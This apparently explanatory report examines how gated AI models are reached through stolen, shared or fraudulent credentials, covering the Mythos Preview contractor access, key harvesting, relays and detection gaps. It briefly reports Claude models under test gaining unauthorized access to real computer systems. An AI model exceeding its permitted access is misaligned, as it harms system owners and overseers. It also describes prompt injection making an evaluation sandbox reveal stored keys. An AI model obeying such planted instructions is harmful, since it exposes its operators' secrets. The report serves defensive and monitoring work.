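# Detecting and responding to unauthorized use of gated AI models through valid credentials

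## What is a gated model, and when is its use unauthorized?

A gated model is an AI model, reached over the internet, that only approved people or organisations may use, or whose developer limits its use by country, purpose or tier. The model runs on the developer's computers or on those of a cloud platform such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The customer's program sends text to the model and receives text back, but the customer never receives a copy of the model. The service controls access by checking each request for a credential, which can be a password, an API key, a session token, a cloud identity or anything else it accepts as proof of permission.

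Developers restrict access to models for several reasons. Anthropic and OpenAI limit access to their strongest cybersecurity models because the same skill can be used to find flaws to fix or to exploit. Anthropic also serves only a list of supported countries. People excluded by these rules can use a working credential to gain access without breaking into anything.

### The path of a request

Suppose a firm pays for access to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and one of its programmers writes a script that uses Claude to summarise documents. The programmer first creates an API key, a long secret string tied to the firm's account. The *Authentication* page of Anthropic's developer manual describes the key as a static secret sent with every request. The script sends the key, the model's name and the document to an endpoint, the network address where the service receives requests.

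The service looks up the key. If the key is malformed, expired or revoked, the service rejects the request with error code 401. If the key is valid, the service identifies the organisation that owns it and checks whether that organisation may use the model and is within its limits. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists code 403 for a valid key that lacks permission and 429 for a customer over its rate limit. The document reaches the model only after these checks. The reply includes a request number and, as Anthropic's *API overview* explains, the organisation's identifier. The service then charges the organisation for the tokens, the small chunks of text in which providers measure use.

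A request typed into a chat website follows nearly the same route. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The user logs in, the service issues a session token, and the browser attaches that token to each later request. The service validates the token, finds the account behind it, checks permissions and quota, runs the model and records the usage against the account.

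Authentication checks the credential, and authorization checks permission. Authorization is meant to decide whether a particular person may do something, but the service has only an account and a list of what that account may do, so it allows any request the rightful owner could make. A stolen credential therefore passes both checks without producing an error. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for credentials of this type, includes this weakness in its definition of a "bearer token", which anyone holding it can use without proving possession of a cryptographic key.

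Customers can narrow the gap by limiting how their keys work. Anthropic lets them make a key expire after as little as three hours or restrict it to certain network addresses. They can also replace static keys by having each program exchange an identity from its cloud platform for a short-lived token. Anthropic warns that this exchange is only as secure as the cloud credential behind it, since a thief who steals a long-lived one may be able to create short-lived tokens too. Some older keys are riskier than other static keys because they belong to a workspace rather than a user, and keep working after the employee who created them leaves.

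### Two gates built in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access for defensive work to eleven outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model through Anthropic or through a cloud provider. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced that the model was available the same day on Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, so from the start users could get access through a company other than the developer.

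OpenAI had started its own programme two months earlier. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code reads the same whether a defender or an attacker wrote it, so OpenAI vetted the person making the request. Anyone who passed verification could use the models with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this wide, tiered design with Anthropic's short list of organisations.

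The two designs have since grown alike. Glasswing's members are moving into the top tier of a scheme that Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out as it stood after an update on 6 October 2026:

- Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Individuals as well as organisations may apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
- Red Team Access covers authorized attacks on an organisation's own or a consenting party's systems. Only organisations may apply, for up to 75 users each.
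- Specialized Access covers attack testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, for up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government.

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; organisations also supply a business registration number. In Anthropic's developer console, the two upper tiers work only when API keys are switched off, and from 15 December 2026 Defense Access will refuse static keys as well. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the line's current model goes to vetted security and life-science users through such programmes.

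OpenAI now calls its programme Daybreak Access. Daybreak Blue relaxes refusals in some general models for defensive work, and individuals in it must own a physical security key. Daybreak Red, which takes applications only from organisations, adds models trained specially for cybersecurity. The strongest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval and accepts requests only from approved network addresses. OpenAI also forbids members from reselling access, forwarding other people's requests through it or building it into a product for customers. Vetting establishes who received approval, but someone else could later send the requests.

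Governments can also impose a gate. On 12 June 2026, a White House directive barred foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, from using Mythos 5 and a sister model, Fable 5. Anthropic responded by pausing both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported. It later restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations with the government's approval. A nationality rule is hard to enforce on each request because a key identifies the account but not the user's nationality.

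### Three kinds of unauthorized use

In this report, use is unauthorized when a request passes both checks but comes from someone the provider never agreed to serve. This happens when someone steals a credential, an owner lends or resells one, or someone opens an account under a false identity.

When someone steals a credential, its owner can review a day's requests and identify those they didn't make. Investigators can also compare the activity with the account's earlier legitimate use and look for a new network address, new working hours or a tenfold rise in volume. Such changes can be hard to detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacktivist who collected exposed keys and rotated among them, which let the intruder's traffic blend in with the owners' traffic.

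An account owner who lends or sells access will not complain, and may lie when asked. If the sharing began on the first day, the account's usage may show no change in pattern. An investigator therefore has to look for signs that many unrelated people are using one account, and then read the contract, because sharing is a breach only if the terms make it one. Hou and colleagues reviewed the terms of 62 AI services and found that 48 restricted account sharing and 50 restricted passing the service on to others, though some of these restrictions applied only under certain conditions. Under Anthropic's verification programme, a member who serves customers through it without separate approval can lose access altogether.

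An account opened under a false identity was not stolen from anyone and has no history of legitimate use. The same operator sends every request, so the requests resemble each other and comparing the account with its own history reveals little. The useful evidence is mostly outside the requests, in identity documents, payment cards, and links to other accounts. Much of this trade goes through relays, which are services that forward their own users' requests to a model through accounts the relays control. Anthropic reports relays that open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen cards.

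Real cases mix the three. The same relays also run on stolen keys. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report sent its victims to a lookalike verification page that passed their answers through to a real identity check, then captured the verified session. The documents and the person in them are genuine in such a case, but somebody else is using the account, so an investigator who checked only the documents would clear it.

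Using a model through someone else's credential is different from stealing the model itself. A model consists of its weights, the numbers that training produces. Someone who copied the weights could run the model on private hardware, with no endpoint, no log and no access for the developer to revoke. Detection is possible only because a person with a borrowed or stolen credential still depends on the provider's computers for every answer.

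Jailbreaking, or talking a model out of its refusals, is a different offence. The user may be the legitimate account holder, and the breach lies in the request. But the two offences can substitute for each other. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. The test measured willingness to answer, not the quality of the answers, and OpenAI was launching the product at the time. Even so, someone who steals a Red customer's credential needs a jailbreak much less.

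### Who can see what

Several parties each hold part of the evidence. Sysdig, a cloud-security company, published an AWS activity log entry for a request made with a stolen credential. The entry included the cloud identity, the key, the sender's network address, the client software and the model, but not the prompt. AWS leaves prompts and replies out of that log and stores them only if the customer turns on a separate setting. The table shows which evidence each party usually holds.

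| | Identity | Network address | Volume | Content | Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Its own staff and keys, but not an intruder's name | Yes, in cloud logs | Yes | Its own; an intruder's only with content logging on | Pays it |
| Cloud platform | The cloud account and identity behind the request | Yes | Yes | Passes through; storage depends on settings | Issues it to cloud customers |
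| Model developer | The organisation that owns the credential | Of whoever connects, possibly a relay | Yes, for direct customers | Yes, for direct customers, within retention terms | Issues it to direct customers |
| Relay | Its own users, as far as they identify themselves | Of its own users | Yes, user by user | Yes, and it may keep a copy | Charges its users |

The developer's row changes most with the route. Anthropic operates some cloud versions of Claude, while AWS operates Bedrock and Google operates one of the versions on its cloud. When the cloud company operates the service, the developer may learn little unless the customer agrees to share data. On Google Cloud Agent Platform, for example, members of the Cyber Verification Program have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts to Mythos models and their replies for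 30 days, though some customers are exempt.

A relay's operator has the most complete view of who is using a model, because the operator can connect the person who sent a request to the account that paid for it. The developer sees only the paying account and the relay's address. The operator also has the least reason to share this information. According to Anthropic, relay operators often save their users' exchanges without telling them, then sell the data.

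### What a thief gains

Anthropic distinguishes three things that come with a stolen credential, and calls them loot, compute and cover.

Loot is the resale value. Brokers buy keys and session tokens and supply them to relays, which use each one until its allowance runs out and then switch to the next. Compute is the chance to run one's own work at someone else's expense. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a data-theft and extortion group, switched to running their attacks through a victim's AI keys once they had them, and used one such key against other organisations for about three weeks. Cover means the activity appears under the owner's name, so an investigator who starts from the account identifies the wrong party.

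These gains conflict. Heavy use produces a bill that someone will eventually read, so a thief who wants to stay hidden has a reason to use the model sparingly.

Anthropic adds that the keys in these cases came from customers' systems and that the intruders never got into its own. It has an interest in saying so, and the claim rests on its word. But the methods it describes, such as searching public code and mobile apps for exposed keys, do not require breaching the developer's systems.

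For a gated model, the list should also include the model itself. Loot and compute are worth money, and a thief with enough money could buy ordinary access to a model instead, but someone excluded from a gated model can't buy access to it. One intruder in the same report, who had taken an AI vendor's keys, tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and failed each time. A few hundred successful requests might have satisfied such a person, and would barely have increased anyone's bill.

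## What happened when outsiders tried to reach restricted models?

In 2026, two groups tried to access Claude models that Anthropic had closed to them. A handful of people from an online forum, one of them a contractor, reportedly began using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. A criminal group that attacked about thirty AI companies in four days wanted an unreleased Claude model but, according to Anthropic, never reached it. The forum members used much simpler methods than the criminal group but started with a better credential.

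### Mythos Preview, April 2026

The story broke on 21 April, two weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) drew on one unnamed person and on documents its reporters had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration backed the account, so somebody almost certainly had working access. The details of how the group got it come from that one source, and Bloomberg's wording suggests that this person was the contractor in the group.

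A group trying to reach Anthropic's Mythos model met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, where members look for information about unreleased models. They use bots to search GitHub and other sites for details that developers have left public. One member did contract work evaluating Anthropic's models for a company that Bloomberg did not name, and had permission to use Anthropic's models and software for that work. The group used the format Anthropic had used for other models to guess where Mythos was hosted. They knew the format from a data breach at Mercor, a startup that recruits people to help train AI models.

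According to the source, the group had used Mythos regularly since 7 April for harmless jobs such as building simple websites, and avoided cybersecurity prompts so that Anthropic would not notice them. The source also claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models. Outsiders can't check the prompts, and a participant has an obvious reason to describe the group as harmless, but the admission that they were hiding is easier to believe.

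Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no evidence that the activity had spread beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Two days later, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cited Bloomberg in reporting that the group still had access.

### Anthropic's account in August

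Anthropic gave more detail in its August 2026 Risk Report, a 186-page assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) summarises the incident. After an outside tip in April, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors, whose workers rate and write examples for AI training, had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. They used the key on models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two of them.

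Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, places the flaw in a data collection platform. The contractors' requests went through the vendor environment, not the production API that ordinary customers use.

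This incident is probably the one Bloomberg reported, though neither summary connects the two. The month, the model and the contractor route match, and the time between the announcement and Bloomberg's article is exactly two weeks. The contractors also reached several models, as Bloomberg's source had claimed. The accounts differ on the method. Bloomberg's source described legitimate evaluation access plus a guess, while Anthropic described a key obtained through a flaw. Both could be true if the group obtained a key on the platform and then guessed the model's name.

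If this was one incident, the tip may well have been Bloomberg's request for comment, and Anthropic had not noticed the access while it lasted. Two incidents would be worse, because separate sets of contractors would have reached the same restricted model in the same month.

What the contractors did with the model is less certain. thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the document, that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. That judgement concerned biological weapons, because the contractors had access without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. thezvi worried more about distillation, in which someone collects a model's outputs to train another model. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's threshold for a successful distillation attack is roughly 10,000 transcripts and a real improvement in the model trained on them. Collecting that many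 in two weeks would take about 30 transcripts an hour, which a script could easily manage, though the volume would be hard to overlook in a log review.

Anthropic's August account shows that people without approval used Mythos, and the company's September misuse report does not contradict this. Anthropic states in the report that none of its misuse cases involved Fable or Mythos-class models, except for one case of illicit distillation. The report covers a period that includes April, but its cases are a selection of notable malicious operations, such as espionage and fraud. They would not include someone who built websites with a model they were never approved to use.

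### The breaches behind the guess

Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the leaked naming format to a breach at Mercor that began with LiteLLM, open-source software that lets a program send requests to many AI providers through one interface. A group called TeamPCP compromised LiteLLM, and Lapsus$, an extortion group, used that compromise to get into Mercor and allegedly took about four terabytes of data. Meta then paused its contracts with Mercor. Tom's Hardware also connects these events to Delve, a LiteLLM supplier that allegedly provided fake security credentials, but does not explain how these let an intruder in.

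breached.company's *Mythos Inside* lists what Lapsus$ claimed to have taken. Most of it was video interviews and identity documents, but there were also API keys and cloud credentials, which breached.company treats as the part that mattered for Anthropic. Bloomberg's source did not say so. In the source's version the Mercor data supplied only the naming format, and the login came from a contractor's job at the unnamed company. The popular summary that the group came in through Mercor therefore goes further than the evidence.

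The leaked format may not have saved the group much work either, because Anthropic publishes the names of its released models. However, the group could not have used public documentation to get an account with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models.

Anthropic had some warning. Hart (2026) points out in the Verge article *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that the Mercor breach was public knowledge before Anthropic released Mythos. Security researcher Lukasz Olejnik told Hart that the failure was "entirely imaginable" and that the industry had dealt with this kind of failure for 20 years. Hart criticizes Anthropic more harshly for leaving a reporter to uncover the access when it could log and track use of the model. The August account supports this criticism, since Anthropic credits an outside tip rather than its own monitoring.

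### GTG-50020

Anthropic is the only source for the other case, which involves a Russian-speaking criminal group it calls GTG-50020. The group used to break into hotel-booking and financial technology platforms. In one intrusion, it stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, through extortion or a sale. It then used the same methods against AI companies.

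The group attacked an AI vendor that ran an automated evaluation sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. The group used prompt injection (slipping instructions into material that an AI system processes) to make the sandbox return its stored credentials, which included the vendor's production API keys for several AI providers. The group then automatically switched its own work to the stolen keys and used them to continue attacking the vendor and unrelated targets.

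In a follow-on campaign, the group used the same infrastructure to attack roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. It had found one approach that worked and repeated it with small adjustments for each target. Anthropic does not say how many of these companies lost keys, which vendor the group attacked first or how Anthropic discovered the group.

The group's stated goal was to reach a pre-release Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed, and it was in a good position to check. Once it knew the group's infrastructure and the stolen keys, it could search its records for both. That is much easier than noticing an unknown intruder, which Anthropic had failed to do with the Mythos contractors. The claim is weaker for any keys or addresses that investigators did not identify.

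### Permission for each model

Both groups had valid credentials, so authentication did not stop either of them. Anthropic does not explain why GTG-50020 failed. It most likely failed because the stolen keys belonged to customers, whose accounts have no permission to use an unreleased model. The service would have refused such a request even if the thief knew the model's exact name.

The contractors worked in an environment used to evaluate and help train Anthropic's models, and they could access Mythos Preview there. Anthropic found that they used models outside their assigned work, which suggests that the assignments were only instructions and that the platform did not check whether each user was allowed to use a given model.

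The same information would have exposed the access early if Anthropic had checked the models each vendor user requested against a list of those assigned to them every day. In its first two weeks, Mythos Preview's only legitimate users were some fifty outside organisations, Anthropic's own staff and any evaluators assigned to it. Even a single harmless request from any other account deserved a phone call. The group used harmless prompts, which might have hidden it from a monitor looking for cyberattacks but would not have affected this check. Anthropic was able to review the logs afterwards, so at least some of the necessary records existed.

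The earliest evidence of GTG-50020's activity would have been at the vendor, whose sandbox was returning production keys that no test needed to reveal. Anthropic could have seen the next sign, the use of a vendor's key from an unfamiliar network address. If the group also tried the stolen keys on unreleased models, each refusal would have been a further clue, because a legitimate customer may mistype a model's name once or twice but has little reason to keep requesting an unreleased one.

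### The model's name as a barrier

After Bloomberg's story, some commentators said the users had simply guessed the model's name. In eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, Shane Fry of RunSafe Security, which sells security software, said they got in "reportedly by just changing a model name". Fry was repeating press reports, so his remark adds no evidence. If the reports are right, only a weak barrier, the model's name, remained between a contractor and the model.

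Suppose a developer names its models by product line, version and release date. Someone who knows the pattern and can narrow the options to five lines, four versions and sixty dates has 1,200 names to try. At one request a second, a script could try them all in twenty minutes. By comparison, a random key of 32 case-sensitive letters and digits has more than 10^57 possibilities.

Using a random string as the model's name would stop the guessing, but every approved user's software has to send the name, so it ends up in code, settings and logs at dozens of organisations. The developer can revoke one person's key in seconds, but can't withdraw a shared name from one person without changing it for everybody. Product names also leak; Quiroz-Gutierrez recalls that Fortune reported the existence of Mythos before its launch, after Anthropic left details in a publicly accessible database.

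If each model has its own permission check, keeping its name secret hardly matters. Mythos Preview's name was public from 7 April, and an ordinary customer still needed approval to use the model. An unannounced name can at best give the provider time to notice an attempt, because wrong guesses produce errors, and a run of errors from one vendor account is a good sign that somebody is searching. That time helps only if someone reads the errors before a guess succeeds, and a group that already knows the naming format may need very few tries.

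### Vendors and contractors

Anthropic's August report also shows how many people could have been in the contractors' position. About 50,000 people had access to its human feedback platforms, according to The Next Web, and they produced around 133 million exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026. The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers. For those eleven months, a setting meant for internal use switched off the platforms' filters for dangerous biology requests and stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged.

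Anthropic later used another of its models to search the saved transcripts. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that did not come from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Because the search was for biological content, it would not have flagged a contractor building websites with the wrong model.

Anthropic concedes that its previous risk report, from February, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also says that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. That person would have had a valid account in their own name, without needing a stolen key or a false identity. The April date implies that Anthropic tightened something that month, but neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is describes new limits on which models a vendor's workers can reach.

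Approved partners also increase the number of people with access. David Lindner, security chief at the software-security company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the roughly 40 companies in the programme, and that a leak "was bound to happen". The estimate is plausible for companies the size of Microsoft and Apple. Lindner also inferred that China must already have the model, but there is no public evidence of this.

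Outside evaluators need access to unreleased models to test them, so developers can't keep them out as easily as they can other vendors. Anthropic reports that some criminal groups now seek restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. Several have attacked services that run LiteLLM, which can hold keys for many providers in a single installation.

An evaluation environment can also fail without an intruder. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were connected to the internet because a third party had misconfigured its evaluation environment.

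## How does working access end up with the wrong people?

According to Anthropic, the stolen access that relays sell comes mostly from customers who accidentally exposed an API key or session token in an app, a website or public code. Thieves find these credentials with automated searches, test them, grade them by the access they give, and then use or sell them. Researchers have measured the leaks and how quickly thieves test the credentials fairly well, but they know much less about the sales.

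### Keys left in the open

A careless developer may add an AI feature to an app by putting their API key in the app itself, so that every user's phone sends the key to the model provider with each question. Anyone who inspects the traffic from their own phone can then copy the key.

*Mind your key* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often iPhone apps let strangers use their AI access. The researchers found 5,619 AI-related apps in the US App Store in October 2025, sampled 1,092, and kept the 444 that testers could use without paying. The testers routed each phone's traffic through a computer that could decrypt it, typed a prepared question into the app and recorded the request. The researchers then sent the request once more, with a harmless question of their own, to see whether a stranger would get an answer.

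Of the phone apps tested, 282 (64%) exposed working access to an AI model. Fifty-four of them sent the provider's key in readable form, and 42 of those keys were for OpenAI. The other 228 sent questions through a server, usually the developer's own, which kept the key off the phone but was badly protected. Of these servers, 92 answered anybody and 136 accepted a token copied from the phone.

A provider can notice when a thief uses a copied key, because the requests come from a new network address. If the thief instead sends requests through the developer's server, without ever holding the key, the provider sees the usual key arriving from the usual address.

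Ninety days after warning the developers, the researchers tried all 282 apps again. Access still worked in 66 and was blocked in 78. One of the tokens that still worked was valid for 100 years. The paper's abstract gives the share still exploitable as 72%, which includes 83 apps whose servers were unreachable and others that returned errors. Developers had revoked only 15 of the 54 readable keys.

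AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with software tools, leak credentials in other ways. People extend them with "skills", which are publicly shared packages of instructions and scripts. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sampled 17,022 skills from a large marketplace and ran the suspicious ones with fake credentials. They found 520 that leaked credentials, 437 of them through carelessness. Most often, the skill's developer had left in a debugging line that printed a credential. An agent reads whatever its scripts print, so a malicious web page could trick it into repeating the credential.

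The credentials in that study included model keys, database passwords and many other kinds. After developers deleted credentials from the code of 107 skills, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. Deleting a leaked key from the original therefore does little good unless the owner also revokes it.

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 1,275,105 secrets for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. That total overstates how many keys to AI models leaked, because it includes keys to databases, search services and other tools that AI developers use. More than 130,000 of the secrets were for Hugging Face, a site best known for models that anyone can download. But leaks of Claude keys grew by 220%. Code that programmers wrote with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contained leaked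 secrets about twice as often as average. GitGuardian thinks this is mainly because people who work faster build more quick demos and paste more keys into them.

A key that was safe to publish can later become dangerous. For over a decade, Google told developers that keys for services such as Maps were not secret. In *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*, Leon reports that a scan of millions of websites found nearly 3,000 such keys that now also work for Gemini, Google's AI model. Willison (2026) explains that this happens when a developer puts a harmless key on a web page to show a map and someone later enables Gemini for the same project. Anyone who copies the key from the unchanged page can then run up charges and read private files.

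### Harvesting and theft

Criminals run the same kinds of scan. A French-speaking operator known as frkoo, whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, used ten rented AWS servers to download 1.8 million Android apps. The servers unpacked each app and searched it for credentials with TruffleHog, a scanner that security teams also use. Confirmed credentials went straight to a Telegram group, sorted into more than 100 types. A second system collected GitHub access tokens. Most of frkoo's confirmed breaches began with credentials from these two systems.

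The scan looked for secrets of every kind, so AI keys were only part of what it found. It would also have missed most of the badly protected servers that Gao and colleagues found, because the apps that used them contained no key. Even with those misses, a scan this large could collect many keys. If one app in a thousand held a working model key, frkoo would have collected 1,800.

Other thieves use malware to copy saved passwords and session tokens from people's computers. A token is often more useful than a password because its owner has already completed the login. Anthropic describes criminals who set up websites offering discounted access to several AI models. Visitors installed a program that looked like Claude Code or a similar tool, and it sent the attackers every credential on the computer. Resetting the account helped only briefly because the malware stayed on the computer and captured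 the next session too.

A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 combined this theft with a second fraud. It sold cheap "Claude" access but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole Anthropic credentials from customers who had genuine Claude accounts, and the group sold those credentials to other relays.

Buyers of cheap access may often get something other than what they ordered. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 relays with the official versions of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave measurably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. With so few relays, this gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Different answers also don't prove that a relay swapped the model, because altered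 instructions or settings could cause them too.

Some skills are designed to steal credentials. Chen and colleagues found 83 malicious skills, including a weather tool that read the user's credential file and sent it to an attacker.

Thieves also try to steal the keys held in gateways such as LiteLLM. Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion that probably began through an exposed LiteLLM gateway. The attackers collected secrets from the running software, copied data from its database and installed a program to mine cryptocurrency. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports attacks on decoy AI servers, including attempts to steal credentials from memory.

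### Testing and grading

A thief who has just copied a key doesn't know whether it works until they test it. Researchers can measure how soon that first test happens by planting a decoy key, which looks real but sends an alert when someone tries to use it.

The fastest attempted misuse occurred in an experiment that ran from 29 August to 3 September 2026. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys With A Fake GrokBot* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes web servers that gave decoy AWS credentials to anyone who requested the right file. An automated visitor took about fifty sets over six days. On two of those days, it tried a stolen credential on Amazon Bedrock within ten seconds of taking it, requesting Amazon's cheapest model. AWS refused every request because the decoys had no permissions. The visitor also looked for files where Claude, Cursor and other AI tools store settings and keys.

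CyberDesserts, a security publication, ran a similar test over five days in May 2026. Its *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that thieves first used six AWS keys between 30 and 105 seconds after taking them, and a seventh after 37 minutes. Machines that had never visited the decoy server used several of the keys, so the original thief must have passed them on. Some of these machines were still testing a key 17 hours after the researchers had shut the server down.

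Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes an older experiment, apparently from early 2025, in which researchers at Entro, a company that sells credential security, posted working AWS keys with restricted permissions on GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit. The first attempt to use a key came after 17 minutes on average and 9 minutes at the fastest. Entro measured from when the key went public, which includes the time someone took to find it, while the 2026 measurements began when a thief picked it up. The difference in times therefore doesn't show that thieves have become a hundred times quicker.

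The first person to try a leaked key may not be a thief. When a writer at the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, posted decoy AWS keys on GitHub, nearly all the attempts to use them came from one company. Security firms and researchers also test leaked keys. Attempts to run models are better evidence of bad intent, and both hrbrmstr and Entro recorded them. However, all these experiments used AWS keys, so none measured how quickly a key issued by Anthropic or OpenAI would be stolen.

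After confirming that a key works, a thief may check what it can do to judge its value. One intruder in Entro's experiment looked up how much the account spent. Another made nine requests to find out which AI models it could use, and intruders made hundreds of attempts to run the models only after such checks. In the CyberDesserts test, one operator spent six minutes trying storage, email and messaging services, because an AWS key can also be worth money to a spammer or a data thief. Anthropic found that criminals grade their finds for resale in the same way.

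A thief who grades stolen keys could also find a gated model by chance. A key found in a random phone app almost certainly belongs to a customer without special approval. But if an approved organisation leaked a key, a routine check of which models it can reach might show the thief that it was worth far more than the rest.

### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The best-known account of how access is sold is *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026), from Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The company set up decoys that imitated badly configured AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The report divides the business into three parts. Bots scan the internet for open AI servers. Other machines test the servers, typically two to eight hours after a public scan, by trying placeholder keys, listing the models and judging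 the quality of the answers. A marketplace called silver.inc then sells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertises on Discord and Telegram and accepts PayPal and cryptocurrency.

The decoys recorded the scanning and testing directly, so the evidence for those steps is the strongest. Cohen and Fogel tied the tests to silver.inc through network addresses, and they attributed the marketplace to someone called "Hecker", partly because that name appeared in its control panel's greeting. But decoys can't record sales, and Cohen and Fogel did not trace access from a particular victim's server to a paying customer.

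The 35,000 figure also covers more than this operation. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign looking for servers that connect AI models to files and databases. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed link between the two. Their average of 972 sessions a day implies about 36 days of recording, but they report 40. There is little independent work to compare with these numbers. *OllamaDrama*, a September 2026 academic study of decoy AI servers, describes such research as "only just emerging".

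For gated models, the larger problem is the type of server. The operation's targets included servers that their owners had left reachable without a password and that ran Ollama, a program for using openly downloadable models on one's own computer. A visitor to such a server needs no credential and steals computing power, since anyone could have downloaded the model. Mythos Preview would not be on such a server because Anthropic has not released its weights.

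The scanners are not very selective. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, found the title question repeatedly in the logs of another decoy. Any working model can answer it, so asking it helps find free computing power but does little to identify a restricted model.

An exposed server can give access to a closed model only if it holds a key to one. A gateway can hold such a key, and so can a company's customer-service chatbot, which may forward a stranger's questions to a commercial provider. The intrusion Microsoft investigated is therefore better evidence of a route to gated models than the thousands of visits to Pillar's decoys, even though it was a single case. The thief would still need a gateway whose owner had permission to use the gated model.

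### Who can raise the alarm

The owner of a leaked or stolen credential never agreed to its use and has good reason to report it, but must first notice the misuse. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described failing to notice a large theft. In March 2026, one of its researchers put a control panel for AI agents on a personal cloud server, behind a Google login. A software flaw disabled the login. An attacker found the site and obtained an agent's API key by asking the agent for it.

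The attacker used the key for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $30,000 a day. METR routinely runs huge tests, so neither heavy use nor strange errors looked unusual. Not everyone could see the requests that the provider had rejected for exceeding the limit on METR's internal dashboard. METR received no bill because the developer had donated the credits, and it could not set a spending limit on the key. Staff eventually realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any test.

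That key gave access only to publicly available models. METR keeps credentials for unreleased models, and for models without their usual safeguards, under tighter control. In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, possibly to reach frontier models. The hackers probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into revealing their logins, but METR found no sign that they had reached any private data.

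Some victims may not report a theft even when they know part of what happened. GTG-50021's customers, whose accounts were stolen, had chosen to buy Claude from an unofficial seller. Reporting the theft to Anthropic would mean explaining where the malware came from.

An owner who lends or sells access won't raise the alarm. The methods described above also miss these deals, because a login that one person hands to another never appears in public code or on a decoy server. The published counts therefore cover mostly accidental leaks and almost no deliberate sharing. This gap matters more than usual for gated models. Anthropic already blocks static API keys in its developer console for its two upper cybersecurity tiers, which removes the most common kind of leak there, but an approved user can still let someone else use a logged-in computer.

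## What do hijacked cloud accounts show about how the abuse unfolds?

A stolen API key from Anthropic or OpenAI is useful mainly for running models. A stolen cloud credential may also let an intruder create users, change permissions and order services. The intruder often has to take several of these steps before making the first real request to a model, and the cloud platform records most of them in the account's activity log.

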